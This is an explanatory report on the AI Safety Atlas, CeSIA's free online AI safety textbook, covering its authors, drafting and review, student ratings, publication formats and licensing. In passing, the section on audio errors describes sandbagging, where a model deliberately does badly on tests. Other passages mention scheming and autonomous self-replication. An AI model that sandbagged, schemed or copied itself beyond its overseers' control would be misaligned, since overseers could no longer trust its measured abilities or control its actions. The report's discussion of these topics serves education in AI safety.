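# The AI Safety Atlas: how CeSIA's online textbook is written, edited, published and funded

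## What the Atlas is and who makes it

The AI Safety Atlas is a free online textbook on AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. The French Center for AI Safety (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, or CeSIA), a Paris non-profit, publishes the book. Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie are the book's main writers. The project's home page describes a "complete learning ecosystem" that also includes courses, guides and videos. The makers call their work distillation, which means rewriting scattered research as a clear, connected explanation.

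The nine chapters are Capabilities, Risks, Strategies, Governance, Evaluations, Specification, Generalization, Scalable Oversight and Interpretability. The first three survey what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and what people could do about it. Each of the other six covers one part of that survey in more depth. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) addresses policymakers, researchers, engineers and concerned citizens.

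### From course notes to a named book

The book grew out of two pieces of teaching. In 2022 Grey joined a discussion group of AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), a reading course from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and wrote a one-page summary of every paper and post on the syllabus. Other AISF groups shared the summaries in a document for people who had no time to read the originals. In a funding proposal posted in 2024 on Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, the authors named these summaries as one of the first inspirations for the textbook.

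Meanwhile, Segerie had begun teaching the Turing Seminar, an accredited AI safety course at two elite French universities, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay. Its first syllabus drew loosely on AISF, so both lines of work go back to the same reading list. In a CV, Segerie (2026) calls the seminar the first university-accredited course on general-purpose AI safety in the European Union. CeSIA made a more cautious claim when it announced its launch, calling the seminar the first such course in France and putting a question mark after the European Union.

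The writing began before CeSIA was founded in March 2024. From 2022 to 2024 Segerie headed the AI safety unit of EffiSciences, a French association. Early chapters were in use by 2023, when participants in the French and German rounds of ML4Good, a series of ten-day bootcamps that Segerie founded, read them and sent comments. By the time of the Manifund proposal, the authors had worked on the book for seven or eight months without funding. They judged it about half finished and expected to need six more months for a good final version.

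The proposal had ten topics, but the published book has nine chapters. It omits agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. In 2025 the team proposed this as a possible new chapter, but only at the highest level of funding they asked for. Evaluations and governance were at the end of the 2024 plan and are now in the middle, before the technical chapters on specification, generalization and oversight. Grey and colleagues treat Evaluations as the start of the technical sequence because test results can trigger both policy and engineering decisions.

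The textbook got its current name late. When Segerie posted the third chapter, *AI Safety Strategies Landscape* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2024), on the forum LessWrong under his first name in May 2024, he still referred to "the full draft textbook". He announced the new title, "The AI Safety Atlas", in a comment under the Manifund proposal, and CeSIA was using it by its launch announcement, in the run-up to the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

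### Who does what

The fullest account of who does what is in a second funding application, which the team posted on Manifund in early 2025. It describes Grey as the "primary author and project developer", contributing to research, writing, the website and the videos. Grey had written scripts on AI safety for the YouTube channel Rational Animations and explained dozens of concepts for AI Safety Info, a question-and-answer site that Rob Miles leads. He had also worked in software development and cyber security, and is co-founder and chief technology officer of the group Equilibria Network.

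Segerie is CeSIA's executive director and, according to the 2026 CV, "Scientific Director and co-author" of the Atlas. He trained as an engineer at the École Nationale des Ponts et Chaussées, then took the master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay that he now teaches in. Before moving into AI safety, he was chief technology officer of the start-up Omniscience, where he built a search engine for semi-automated literature reviews.

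Segerie probably doesn't spend most of his time on the book. According to the same CV, he leads a team of seven on French, European and international AI policy, advises the OECD and evaluates risks for the EU's AI Office. The 2025 application reports "just one full-time team member", who handles everything from content to technical infrastructure. That description fits Grey, whose hours may have changed since early 2025. The project seems to have continued. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last modified in July 2026, lists it as "Active". This is thin evidence, but it agrees with Segerie's CV, which uses the present tense.

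The title "primary author" does not mean that one person wrote every chapter. Segerie's LessWrong post carries his name alone, and in it he explains that he wrote the text to consolidate what he knew, so at least the 2024 version of the Strategies chapter was largely his work.

The two contributing authors are Jeanne Salle and Charles Martinet. The 2024 proposal introduced three authors, including Salle. She has taught the Turing Seminar at ENS Ulm and ran a weekly reading group on AI safety. In 2024 she was also working on a project in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute. Martinet, who first appears in the 2025 application, is CeSIA's head of policy and a research affiliate of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. He previously worked at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

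The project also has two advisors. Vincent Corruble is a professor of computer science at Sorbonne University and a research fellow at CHAI, a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on AI compatible with human interests. Fabien Roger, the scientific advisor, worked at the safety research organisation Redwood Research before joining the AI company Anthropic. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that Segerie started, lists Roger in its *Individual Signatories* as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. The book's Evaluations chapter discusses Anthropic's policy for deciding when to scale up its models, and Roger is among the people thanked for help with that chapter. Readers may want to know about this connection, though it is not a sign of bias.

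### How the credits differ

The team has also published two chapters as papers, with shorter author lists. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) presents the Evaluations chapter, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) presents the Risks chapter. The table compares the papers' author lists with the website's credits as of September 2025.

| Person | Grey and colleagues, website | Grey and Segerie on evaluations | Grey and Segerie on risks |
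|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Grey | author | author | author |
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | author | author | author |
| Jeanne Salle | author | thanked | thanked |
| Charles Martinet | author | absent | thanked |
| Vincent Corruble | advisor | absent | thanked |
| Fabien Roger | advisor | thanked | absent |

The most likely explanation is that the website credits people for the book as a whole, while the papers credit them chapter by chapter. If so, Salle and Martinet wrote parts of other chapters, and Salle gave smaller help with both of these chapters and Martinet with only the Risks chapter. The credits don't assign either of them a particular chapter, so how much they wrote is unknown. The website's suggested citation names Grey and Segerie and includes everyone else under "et al."

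The credits list no editor, so readers have no named person, separate from the two main writers, who is responsible for the text as a whole. Ryan Kidd, whose 2024 grant allowed Grey to start working full-time, referred at the time to "the proposed editor, Professor Vincent Corruble", who had offered to proofread the text. Kidd also urged the authors to find further editors with experience in safety strategy and governance. Martinet has such experience but joined as an author, and Corruble's title became advisor. Either may well have edited chapters without being credited as an editor.

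A looser circle of teachers and organisers surrounds these six. Camille Berger, whom both papers thank, co-led the Turing Seminar while the book was in development. Alejandro Acelas, thanked for the Risks chapter, planned to use it in a bootcamp, and Josh Thorsteinson, thanked on the website, helped bring the Atlas into a course in Vancouver. Six of the people thanked in these three places also left mostly warm comments under the 2025 funding application. They know the book better than most people but are not disinterested reviewers.

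### Why the authors wanted one text

Most introductory courses in AI safety give students a list of links to papers and blog posts. The 2024 proposal objected that such readings are not self-contained. A post written for researchers assumes background that a newcomer lacks, so the newcomer has to follow its links to other posts, and then the links in those. One item on the syllabus can therefore take much longer than its advertised reading time.

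Inconsistent vocabulary makes this worse. Different writers use "specification gaming", "reward hacking", "reward misspecification" and "proxy gaming" for roughly the same problems, in which a system scores well on the goal its designers wrote down but misses the one they had in mind. "Deceptive alignment" and "scheming" also overlap. Because the field draws on philosophy, economics, mathematics and cognitive science, a student can meet the same idea in several formulations without recognising it. The authors reported seeing working researchers lose time in discussions because of the same confusion. A single book can define each term once and explain how it relates to similar terms.

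The 2025 application added an economic argument, taken from a 2017 essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter. Explaining an idea well takes the writer the same effort whether ten people read the explanation or ten thousand, but every reader of a bad explanation has to puzzle it out separately. If a clear chapter saves several hundred students an hour each, it saves several hundred hours in total. The authors think few people take up this work because researchers get more credit for new results than for explaining old ones.

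Their evidence is weaker than their reasoning. Grey observed that about half the participants in AISF groups had left by the fourth week, and that often only two or three out of ten or twelve still came regularly at the end. The most common complaint was about the pace. But people drop out of voluntary courses for many reasons, and Grey had no comparison group that read a continuous text. The proposal also reports that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred the draft to BlueDot's materials, but it doesn't give the number of people asked or the wording of the question, and the participants were attending a bootcamp that one of the book's authors had founded. The figure probably does show that students like having one text, but it doesn't measure whether they learn more from it.

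A textbook also has the drawback of presenting the field through two or three writers, whereas a reading list exposes students to many who disagree. Acelas raised a similar worry about a recorded talk on the Risks chapter. He found it clear and informative but did not want his participants to have only its perspective. Segerie himself writes in his draft of Strategies that the field's researchers disagree about what the core problems are, so relying on a few writers matters more than it would in a settled subject.

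### The authors' comparison with BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety

The authors wrote the comparisons that follow while seeking funding, so they had reason to show that the Atlas filled a gap.

The Atlas team's tone toward BlueDot changed within a year. In 2024 they called the typical course a patchwork of links, noted that the AISF curriculum was almost five years old, and hoped that BlueDot would adopt their book as its textbook. They had modelled the book's structure on AISF to make that easy. In the 2025 application they praised BlueDot for "carefully curating the best existing explanations" and offered the Atlas as a base layer that BlueDot and others could build on. In both documents, the underlying distinction is that BlueDot selects and arranges what others have written, while the Atlas team writes new explanations.

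The other comparison is with Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, the textbook of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The Atlas authors consider it broader and less technical than their own book. They say it gives much of its space to safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems, and covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability together in one subsection, while the Atlas has a full chapter on each. The contrast holds for evaluations and interpretability, but none of the Atlas's nine chapters is about monitoring as such. *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the Center for AI Safety's post launching its book, supports the general picture. It advertises an interdisciplinary approach and treats safety as more than a machine learning problem.

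The authors also distinguished the two books by audience, but that distinction now holds less well. In 2024 they said Hendrycks's book was for readers of any background and theirs was for future engineers and researchers. A year later they described policymakers and the wider public as readers too, and the website is now addressed to all of these groups. The remaining difference is mainly in how deeply the books cover technical methods, and a course organiser could reasonably assign the opening chapters of either.

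## How a chapter is drafted, reviewed and revised

Most of the evidence about how the team works comes from its two funding applications on Manifund and a progress update that Grey posted under the earlier one. The authors gather sources, write a draft, get line-by-line comments, test it on students, collect ratings and then rewrite. These steps have overlapped, with students reading some chapters while the authors were still writing others.

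### Gathering the sources

The early chapters drew on lectures and a fairly small number of texts. In the 2024 plan, for example, the authors proposed to use material from three lectures by the researcher Evan Hubinger to cover goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. A year later they thought the chapter explained its concepts adequately but relied mainly on a few papers from Google DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wanted to add experiments and the wider machine learning literature on why different ways of training a network lead it to learn different solutions.

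By then the authors had noticed that students benefited most from connections between concepts, and that the early chapters had too few of them. The literature was also growing faster than the authors could read it. In response, they began to build software that analyses hundreds of sources at once, which they called an "AI-augmented distillation pipeline". According to the 2025 application on Manifund, the sources include research papers, blog posts from forums such as LessWrong, podcast transcripts, reports from think tanks such as RAND, and materials from other courses, including BlueDot's.

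The team did not explain in the application what the software does with a source after finding it. It might rank the source, summarise it or draft text from it. Grey had earlier helped build a chatbot for AI Safety Info that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages and a language model answers from them, and the pipeline may work similarly. The team was still developing its scrapers and aggregators and hoped to build a full research assistant with more money, so in early 2025 the pipeline was probably closer to a set of search tools than to an automated writer.

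At that point the team had used the pipeline only for the Evaluations chapter and parts of Risks. Its use may have spread to the other seven chapters since, but there is no public sign of this. The book's later, undated *Impact* page advertises more than 650 academic sources but does not mention the pipeline, and the team could have reached that number by ordinary reading.

A wider search does not guarantee better sources. Grey and Segerie's Risks paper takes its figures on the success of AI-written phishing emails from a general taxonomy of AI risks. It cites Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, alongside a 2025 survey, for experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction. A journal editor would probably have asked for the original studies.

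The Evaluations paper is subtitled "A Systematic Literature Review". Researchers who write a systematic review normally report which databases they searched, with what terms and up to what date, and how they decided which studies to include, so that others can repeat the search and see what it missed. The paper has no methods section, and Grey and Segerie give no such protocol in their introduction. On language model benchmarks, they write that they "can't possibly be exhaustive". They do classify evaluations systematically, by the property they measure, the technique they use and the framework they feed into. The paper is a broad, carefully structured survey, but readers can't tell how Grey and Segerie chose the studies in it. The *Impact* page advertises a publication on the team's "literature review methodology". If CeSIA means the Evaluations paper, the description is inaccurate.

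### Drafting and line-by-line comments

The 2024 plan gave each chapter several layers so that readers short of time could follow the main argument. Each chapter would have a one-page summary, a one-paragraph summary of each section, technical detail in the sections themselves, and full algorithms and proofs in appendices. The September 2025 text of Risks roughly follows this plan. Its introduction summarises the main categories of risk, boxes marked as optional cover side topics, and two appendices contain probability estimates and fictional scenarios.

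The authors also changed how they open paragraphs. In CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, an earlier web version of part of the chapter, most paragraphs begin with a question, such as "How does AI enhance vulnerability discovery?" By September 2025 the authors had turned most of these questions into statements, and this one became "AI enhances vulnerability discovery." Someone who reads only the opening sentences now gets the argument as well as the topics.

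The authors write in Google Docs, where collaborators can comment on individual lines, and export a clean copy to the website for students. Grey explained in the progress update that this makes it easy to add new papers and corrections. A reader who knows one topic well can also correct a single paragraph without reviewing the whole chapter.

The acknowledgements give some idea of who comments. The Evaluations paper thanks six people and the Risks paper thanks ten. An earlier web version, *Risks* (Grey and Segerie, 2024), last updated on 20 November 2024, had already thanked the same ten people in the same order. Much of the chapter was rewritten over the next ten months. The same ten people may have read it again, or the new text may have had no new outside readers, or none that the authors thought to name.

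The earlier web text has two pairs of nearly identical paragraphs, one about chatbots and biological information and the other about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a false missile warning in 1983. The September 2025 text keeps only one paragraph from each pair, but it has a new repetition in an appendix, where a story about automated companies twice gives the same order to move 47 boxes to a loading dock. The Evaluations paper wrongly expands METR as "Model Evaluation for Trustworthy AI", when it stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. A copy editor would probably have found these small mistakes.

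### Expert review

Corruble offered to proofread the book and could put the authors in touch with a scientific editor specialising in machine learning. Loppukilpailija, another commenter on Manifund, supported Kidd's call for editors experienced in strategy and governance, and advised the authors to set aside time to collect detailed feedback from many experts and work it into the text.

Judging by the credits, the authors followed this advice only in part. Martinet joined them, but the credits list no editor. The Evaluations paper doesn't thank Corruble, so he may not have proofread every chapter. There is also no record of a formal peer review, in which independent referees assess a text and an editor decides whether to publish it. The authors posted both papers as preprints, which don't require such a review.

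Informal comments can still come from experts. The Evaluations paper thanks Roger and Maxime Riché, who described himself on Manifund as an AI safety research engineer and called the chapter "a pretty good in-depth introduction". But readers can't tell from the acknowledgements whether a person checked a whole chapter or commented on a few lines, or whether the authors accepted the comments.

For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which several governments support, lists its civil society and industry reviewers separately, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the African Centre for Technology Studies. A named chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. It would be unfair to expect a small non-profit to match this, but the Atlas team could, with very little effort, state what each reviewer read.

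### Trials with students

Students have done more of the testing than outside experts. Before the 2024 application, they read drafts at ML4Good, in the Turing Seminar and in a course run by AI Safety North. Segerie had by then taught the seminar three times and ML4Good six times. The authors used students' questions in class to decide which points needed more explanation. Camille Berger, who co-led the seminar, confirmed on Manifund that Segerie sought students' feedback and revised the text in response.

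Teaching from a draft can show authors where an explanation fails, which an expert may not notice. But students are unlikely to spot a misreported study or a missing counterargument. In the anonymous comments that the authors published in 2024, students praised the writing as clear, concise and easy to follow, but didn't discuss whether particular claims were correct. The authors had picked these comments for a funding application, so the comments are not a representative sample.

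Some courses collected feedback on their own forms. In the progress update, Grey planned to add a form at the end of every chapter so that independent readers could respond too. By early 2025 the team was tracking each chapter's overall rating, the clarity of the writing, how well readers thought they had understood it, ratings for individual sections, and requests for improvement sorted by type. Students mainly asked for more connections between concepts, fuller coverage and more visual explanations. The authors can use the section ratings to find the weak part of a chapter that readers otherwise like.

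### What the ratings show

In its 2025 Manifund application, the team reported an average rating of 4.2 out of 5 for newer chapters and 3.7 for older ones, and attributed the improvement to greater experience and better methods. The target was 4.5, both for understanding and for how likely readers were to recommend the text.

That explanation is plausible, but the team did not report how many people gave ratings, which chapters counted as new, or whether the same readers rated both groups. The number of ratings affects how likely it is that the gap arose by chance. If individual ratings typically differ from their average by about one point, then with 20 ratings in each group the standard error of the difference between the averages would be √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32, and a gap of 0.5 could easily be chance. With 100 ratings in each group, the standard error would be about 0.14, and the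 gap would be unlikely to be chance.

Even a large sample would not show that the new methods caused the improvement, because some topics are easier to explain or more interesting than others. Dropout could also matter if the newer chapters tend to come later in a course, since readers who stay long enough to rate them are probably keener than those who left. The team did not specify which of its measures the 4.2 refers to, so it is unclear how far the book is from its target. Readers who feel they have understood a chapter might still do badly on a test of it.

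The claim that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred the draft to BlueDot's materials has similar gaps. It omits the sample size, but even if only 20 people had answered and 18 had preferred the draft, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%, which is still a clear majority. The more serious gap is that it omits whether participants had read both sets of materials on the same topics, or whether some had met BlueDot's only in an earlier course. A better test would give each set to one of two similar groups and compare how much they learned.

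### A correction to the Risks chapter

Acelas sent his comments on the recorded Risks talk to Segerie, who encouraged him to post them under the 2025 application on Manifund. Acelas objected to how the speaker had summarised two biosecurity studies, and he didn't want his participants to get only the talk's perspective.

One study tested whether students could get dangerous biological information from chatbots. Acelas pointed out that the chatbots' plans contained many critical errors and would not have worked, although newer models were making fewer of them. The other study tested whether companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders properly. The talk had left out that a leading expert advised the participants, and that anyone who got through the screening would still face difficult laboratory work. Without these caveats, both studies make the danger look more immediate than it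 was.

CeSIA's earlier web text described the chatbot study without mentioning the flaws in the plans, but added that, according to a US commission, AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what people could already find on the internet. In the September 2025 text, Grey and Segerie kept that conclusion and added a footnote explaining that the students were taking a relevant course and had heard experts discuss the risks, and that using the information would still require laboratory skills. This is an improvement, but the footnote omits the plans' critical failures, which were Acelas's main point about the study. The sentence it is attached to still describes the students as having no biology background.

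The footnote also seems to mix up the two studies. Acelas described how participants in the DNA study tried to get past the companies' screening. The footnote attributes very similar efforts to students in the chatbot study and treats them as attempts to get past the chatbots' safeguards. The new text also has a paragraph on what appears to be the DNA study, which the earlier version did not cover. This paragraph doesn't mention the expert's advice.

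Acelas's objection therefore got a partial answer at best, and a referee who had seen both the objection and the new text would probably have asked for the footnote to be revised again. The authors were already thanking Acelas in November 2024, before he posted the objection, so the acknowledgements don't show whether he prompted the footnote. The rest of the passage became more careful. The authors now date the commission's conclusion to late 2024 and warn that tests of biological knowledge miss many real-world difficulties. They also report that experts had underestimated how soon AI would match specialists at solving virology problems.

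### Whether one author can keep pace

The team considers a chapter update a substantial rewrite. It estimated that each section needs at least 20 hours for readers' feedback, a new literature review, original diagrams and connections to other chapters. At three to five sections per chapter, that is 60 to 100 hours per chapter and 540 to 900 hours for all nine.

The true total is probably higher, judging by the two chapters published as papers. Risks has six numbered main sections and Evaluations has nine, not counting introductions and conclusions. At 20 hours per section, these chapters would take 120 and 180 hours. If the other seven chapters fall within the team's range, the whole book would take between 720 and 1,000 hours.

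A full-time year in France is about 1,600 hours, so one pass through the book would take roughly 45% to 63% of one person's year. In early 2025 the team's only full-time member also handled the website, the software and the videos. The plan for a fully funded year included at least four videos at about 40 hours each, a new chapter and better discussion guides. One pass through the book and this other work might just fit into a year, but a second pass would not. One full-time author can therefore probably update each chapter about once a year.

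For some parts of the book that is often enough. An explanation of why it is hard to specify a goal should last for several years, but descriptions of what current models can do go out of date much sooner. In the September 2025 text, Grey and Segerie discuss autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. They report that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, far shorter than the weeks-long tasks they thought replication would require. They add that models "consistently fail at complex multistep tasks".

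OpenAI had released GPT-5 only the month before, so the authors included it quickly. As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the sentence about multistep tasks is no longer true. Changing the figure would take a few minutes, but the authors use it to judge how far models are from being able to replicate themselves, and they would have to reconsider that judgement too. The Evaluations chapter has its own sections on autonomous replication and sustained task execution, which may need the same changes. The connections between chapters that students value also make the book harder to maintain.

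A revision can also leave an out-of-date statement in place. In the earlier web text, the authors wrote that the US military's Replicator programme "aims to" deploy thousands of autonomous drones by 2025, and they kept that wording in the version of 23 September 2025.

The authors have long expected parts of their book to become outdated. In the 2024 draft of Strategies, Charbel-Raphaël warned that new insights could challenge many of the textbook's high-level considerations. The first funding application allowed for "occasional rewrites", but by 2025 the team listed outdated content among the project's main risks. The team hoped the pipeline would speed up the work. Otherwise, it expected either to narrow the book's scope considerably or to ask for funding for more researchers and editors.

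Faster searching would help most with the literature review, which is only one part of the 20 hours. Someone still has to decide whether a new result changes the argument and then find every passage that depends on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which has a secretariat of 13 people, stays current partly by issuing shorter "key updates" between full editions. A similar update on current models would let the Atlas's author correct the passages that go out of date fastest without rewriting whole chapters.

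## How chapters are published: website, versions, papers, audio and video

When the authors have finished revising a chapter in Google Docs, they export it to the website. A program can then convert it to LaTeX, the typesetting system most computer scientists use for papers, and produce a PDF. In its 2025 Manifund application, the team listed this "automated pipeline" among the things it had built, but said that the parser, which converts chapters to other formats, needed more work before the quality would be consistent. Two chapters have since come out as papers, so the conversion works, though perhaps with some correction by hand.

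Every written format starts from the same text, so the authors can correct a mistake once and export the chapter again. But the correction appears only in the formats they regenerate. A paper on arXiv, the main repository for computer science preprints, changes only when its authors submit a new version. Someone also has to edit any forum post, and the authors would have to remake a recording to correct it.

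### What the website adds to the text

The authors built the website partly for academic recognition. In the 2024 proposal on Manifund, they said they wanted something that was more formal than a blog post and that other writers could cite. They took the design from Distill, an online journal known for machine learning articles with interactive diagrams. They hoped that readers would one day be able to design reward functions to see how specification gaming arises, or explore small grid worlds to see how a learned goal can fail.

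The site embeds live forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so readers see current estimates of when AI might reach some milestone. CeSIA also lists interactive charts from other organisations and custom-designed figures among the features of the nine chapters. It lists no exercises there, although Grey and colleagues promise "interactive exercises" on the home page.

With a live forecast, the authors don't have to replace a screenshot every few months, but they still have to check that the surrounding paragraph fits the new number. Definitions can also fail to match the text. When a reader moves the cursor over a technical term, a definition from AI Safety Info appears. This saves newcomers a search, but the authors wanted the whole book to use one vocabulary, and AI Safety Info is a separate project. If it defines "scheming" a little differently from the chapter, the reader gets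 two meanings on the same page.

Each chapter page gives an estimated reading time. The core text of the first five chapters should take nearly nine hours (529 minutes). Course organisers need such estimates, and the authors had criticised BlueDot's reading course for underestimating its reading times. By late 2024, readers could also download chapters to read offline.

Many figures on the site have the placeholder "Enter image alt description" instead of a description that software can read aloud to blind readers, though the captions partly make up for this. Two other pages show the stray text "[object Object]", which usually means a program has printed data without formatting it first. The 2025 application had listed "reliable content rendering" as something the site still needed.

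### The Risks chapter as a web page and as a paper

The web edition of the Risks chapter, Grey and Segerie's *Chapter 02*, is organised differently from the text they submitted to arXiv in August 2025. The web edition's introduction places bioweapons and cyber offences among "risky capabilities", together with deception and autonomous replication. The paper puts bioweapons and cyber offences under misuse instead. Students told to read the capabilities section before a class on bioweapons will therefore find the topic there only in the web edition.

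In the paper, interactive figures become still images. A chart of reported AI incidents, for example, has a note that the interactive version is on the website. The loss is small, and a fixed image has the advantage of staying the same after someone cites it. But the paper numbers interactive figures separately from ordinary ones, so two different figures can have the same number.

The paper also reads like part of a longer book. It opens with "The previous chapter explored AI's rapidly advancing capabilities", but doesn't include that chapter. The title page does identify the text as chapter 2 of the Atlas.

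The chapter's sources are harder to use in print. The only entry in the reference list is the chapter itself, and according to a note, every citation in the text links directly to its source. Without those links, a reader can't tell whether the citation "Yampolskiy, 2024; Yampolsky; 2024" refers to two works or to one work with a misspelling. Services that count citations also depend largely on reference lists, so researchers whose work the chapter uses may get no credit for it. A converter that can produce LaTeX could probably produce a bibliography too, if the authors stored the details of each source.

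The dates under the papers' titles are misleading. The Evaluations paper has an arXiv stamp of 8 May 2025 in the margin but 13 June under the title. The Risks paper was submitted in August but is dated 23 September. The likely cause is a LaTeX command that inserts the current date. According to arXiv's help page *Why Does My Paper Give the Wrong Date?*, the site does not keep PDFs for long and regenerates them from the source files on request, so the command inserts the date of that day. The Risks text is therefore probably about a month older than it looks, and another reader's copy may show a different date.

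### Versions and what to cite

In the progress update of late 2024, Grey promised "a v0 of every chapter on site soon". In software, "v0" usually means a usable version before the first proper release. Three chapters were still missing then, written but not yet polished. All nine have since appeared, but no "v1" seems to have followed. The chapter pages have no version number or change log, only the date of the last update. The table shows what the pages give for Grey and Segerie's *Chapter 01* to *Chapter 05*.

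| Chapter | Credited authors | Last updated | Core reading time | AI-generated audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Grey and Segerie | 20 November 2024 | 94 minutes | yes |
| Risks | Grey and Segerie | 20 November 2024 | 122 minutes | none listed |
| Strategies | Segerie | 1 May 2024 | 62 minutes | none listed |
| Governance | Martinet | 10 December 2024 | 119 minutes | yes |
| Evaluations | Grey and Segerie | 15 January 2025 | 132 minutes | yes |

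These pages are more specific about authorship than the credits for the whole book. Martinet is the only author of Governance, and Segerie is the only author of Strategies.

The update dates on the chapters are only a rough guide. Martinet's *Chapter 04* is marked as last updated in December 2024, but a note about its audio version mentions that the Trump administration had revoked an executive order on AI. That happened in January 2025, so someone edited the page without changing the date. The pages are also on a copy of the site hosted by GitHub, a service for storing code. In 2025 the team planned to move the website to a new framework, and its main address may have newer text.

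The 2024 funding proposal linked to previous versions of the chapters, but readers now have no obvious place to look for older editions. GitHub keeps a history of changes to the files it stores, so if the Atlas's files are public there, that history could serve as a change log, though few students would think to look for it.

Grey and colleagues suggest a citation that names only the two main writers. It gives the year 2024 and the title of the whole book, but no chapter, version or date of access. Using it for a claim in Governance would leave out Martinet's name, and using it for Evaluations would give a year earlier than the chapter's last update.

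For the Risks and Evaluations chapters, it is safer to cite the arXiv paper, with its version number and the date stamped in the margin, because arXiv keeps each numbered version unchanged. For the other seven chapters, a reader can cite the chapter's authors and title, the date of last update and the date of reading. A copy saved in a public web archive would let others check the wording later.

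### Chapters on discussion forums

Some chapters appeared on forums before they were part of a named book. An earlier version of the Capabilities chapter is on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *AI Safety 101*. It begins with foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks, and then covers the role of computing power. In the web edition, Grey and Segerie put a survey of current AI systems before these topics and a section on forecasting after them.

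Segerie posted the Strategies chapter on LessWrong in May 2024, the same month as the last update to the web page, Segerie's *Chapter 03*. The two versions are therefore probably similar, and both are old for a chapter about a fast-changing field. For Evaluations, the team instead posted an announcement, *[Paper] Safety by Measurement*, which summarises the paper and presents it as chapter 5 of the Atlas.

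Forum posts reach readers who would not look for a textbook, and those readers can object publicly in the comments. But search engines may keep sending people to an old draft, which may not mention the newer edition.

### Facilitation guides and certificates

In the 2025 application, the team warned that spreading its effort across text, audio and video could keep all of them from being excellent. Facilitation guides are probably the safest use of that effort, since the team already had courses that needed them.

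Guides for most chapters existed by late 2024. Berger wrote on Manifund that the guide "did most of the heavy-lifting" by supplying entertaining questions for class. In the application itself, the team said that facilitators still needed better material and that it planned to develop the guides further. On CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* page for course organisers, the team now offers public guides, help with designing a curriculum, and certificates that carry the names of CeSIA and the Atlas. Each course sets its own exact requirements, but participants commonly have to attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the textbook, take part in discussions and submit a final project.

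### Audio

Students asked for audio, and the team experimented with NotebookLM, a Google tool that can turn a document into a spoken conversation between two artificial voices. These conversations are normally summaries, so listeners probably get much less than they would from reading a chapter such as Governance, which takes two hours. In early 2025 the team reported that the results still needed human checking, and it hoped to make its own recordings if it had the money. The audio on the chapter pages is still labelled as AI-generated, so the team's own recordings have probably not replaced it.

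The authors checked at least two of the recordings and list the known errors by minute. According to the list for Grey and Segerie's Evaluations chapter, the audio presents OpenAI as the only company that tests whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when several do. It also describes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, as something that developers build in. The authors' correction, that sandbagging "emerges from the AI itself", is also a little too strong, because Grey and Segerie report in their paper on the same subject that researchers have been able to make models underperform selectively.

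The audio of Martinet's chapter confuses frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, with transformative AI, which would reshape the world. A newcomer would be unlikely to notice. The Capabilities page lists no specific errors and has only a request for listeners to report any they find. The recording may be accurate, or nobody may have checked it closely.

Publishing a list of errors in a recording is honest and takes little work, but listeners who don't read the list will hear the mistakes without the corrections. If the authors have a list with timestamps, they could cut the wrong passages or record short replacements, which would take much less time than reading a whole chapter aloud again.

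### Lectures and videos

The team made a pilot video at Sorbonne University and reported positive feedback. It allowed 40 hours for each full video, covering the script, diagrams, recording and editing. As a quicker alternative, it planned to record lectures and edit them very little.

CeSIA lists a series of lectures on YouTube among its publications, and the web editions of Capabilities, Risks and Strategies each begin with an optional overview video. Acelas described the Risks recording he watched as a talk, so at least some of the series is probably filmed lectures. CeSIA does not say how many videos there are, and there is no clear sign that it has produced the professionally edited videos it proposed for higher funding levels.

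Videos are also the hardest format to correct. The Risks paper now has a footnote on one of the studies Acelas had discussed, but a lecture can't be footnoted. If the video on the Risks page is the one he criticised, viewers still hear about both biosecurity studies without the caveats he wanted.

### Print and translations

The first proposal included money for printed copies of the finished book, which the authors wanted to give to some universities. By the following year, facilitators from 13 university AI safety groups had asked for PDFs and printed materials in a joint review of their courses. But the detailed plans included printing and distribution only at the highest level of funding, and CeSIA does not list a printed edition among its publications.

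Teachers can print the two arXiv papers, which are formatted for the page. Evaluations has about 75 pages and Risks more than 90. In early 2025, the team said the whole book was over 600 pages long. Printing single chapters for a course makes more sense than printing the whole book, which would be expensive to replace each time the text changed.

Translations also seem to have remained a plan, since the Civic Tech Field Guide's entry for the book, last modified in July 2026, lists only English. Mandarin was the priority, and volunteers had offered to work on French, German and Portuguese. The team knew that AI tools could produce a basic translation but did not trust them with technical terms. For the most ambitious plan, one part of the application mentions five professional translations and another mentions three languages. Groups in Brazil and a Russian-speaking group have still run courses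 with the material, though the lack of translations probably limits who joins them.

### Which licence applies

Kidd wrote in 2024 that the online book would be free and open-source under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence was an unusual choice for a textbook because its wording refers to software. Open textbooks more often use a Creative Commons licence, which covers text and images and can require credit in a specified form.

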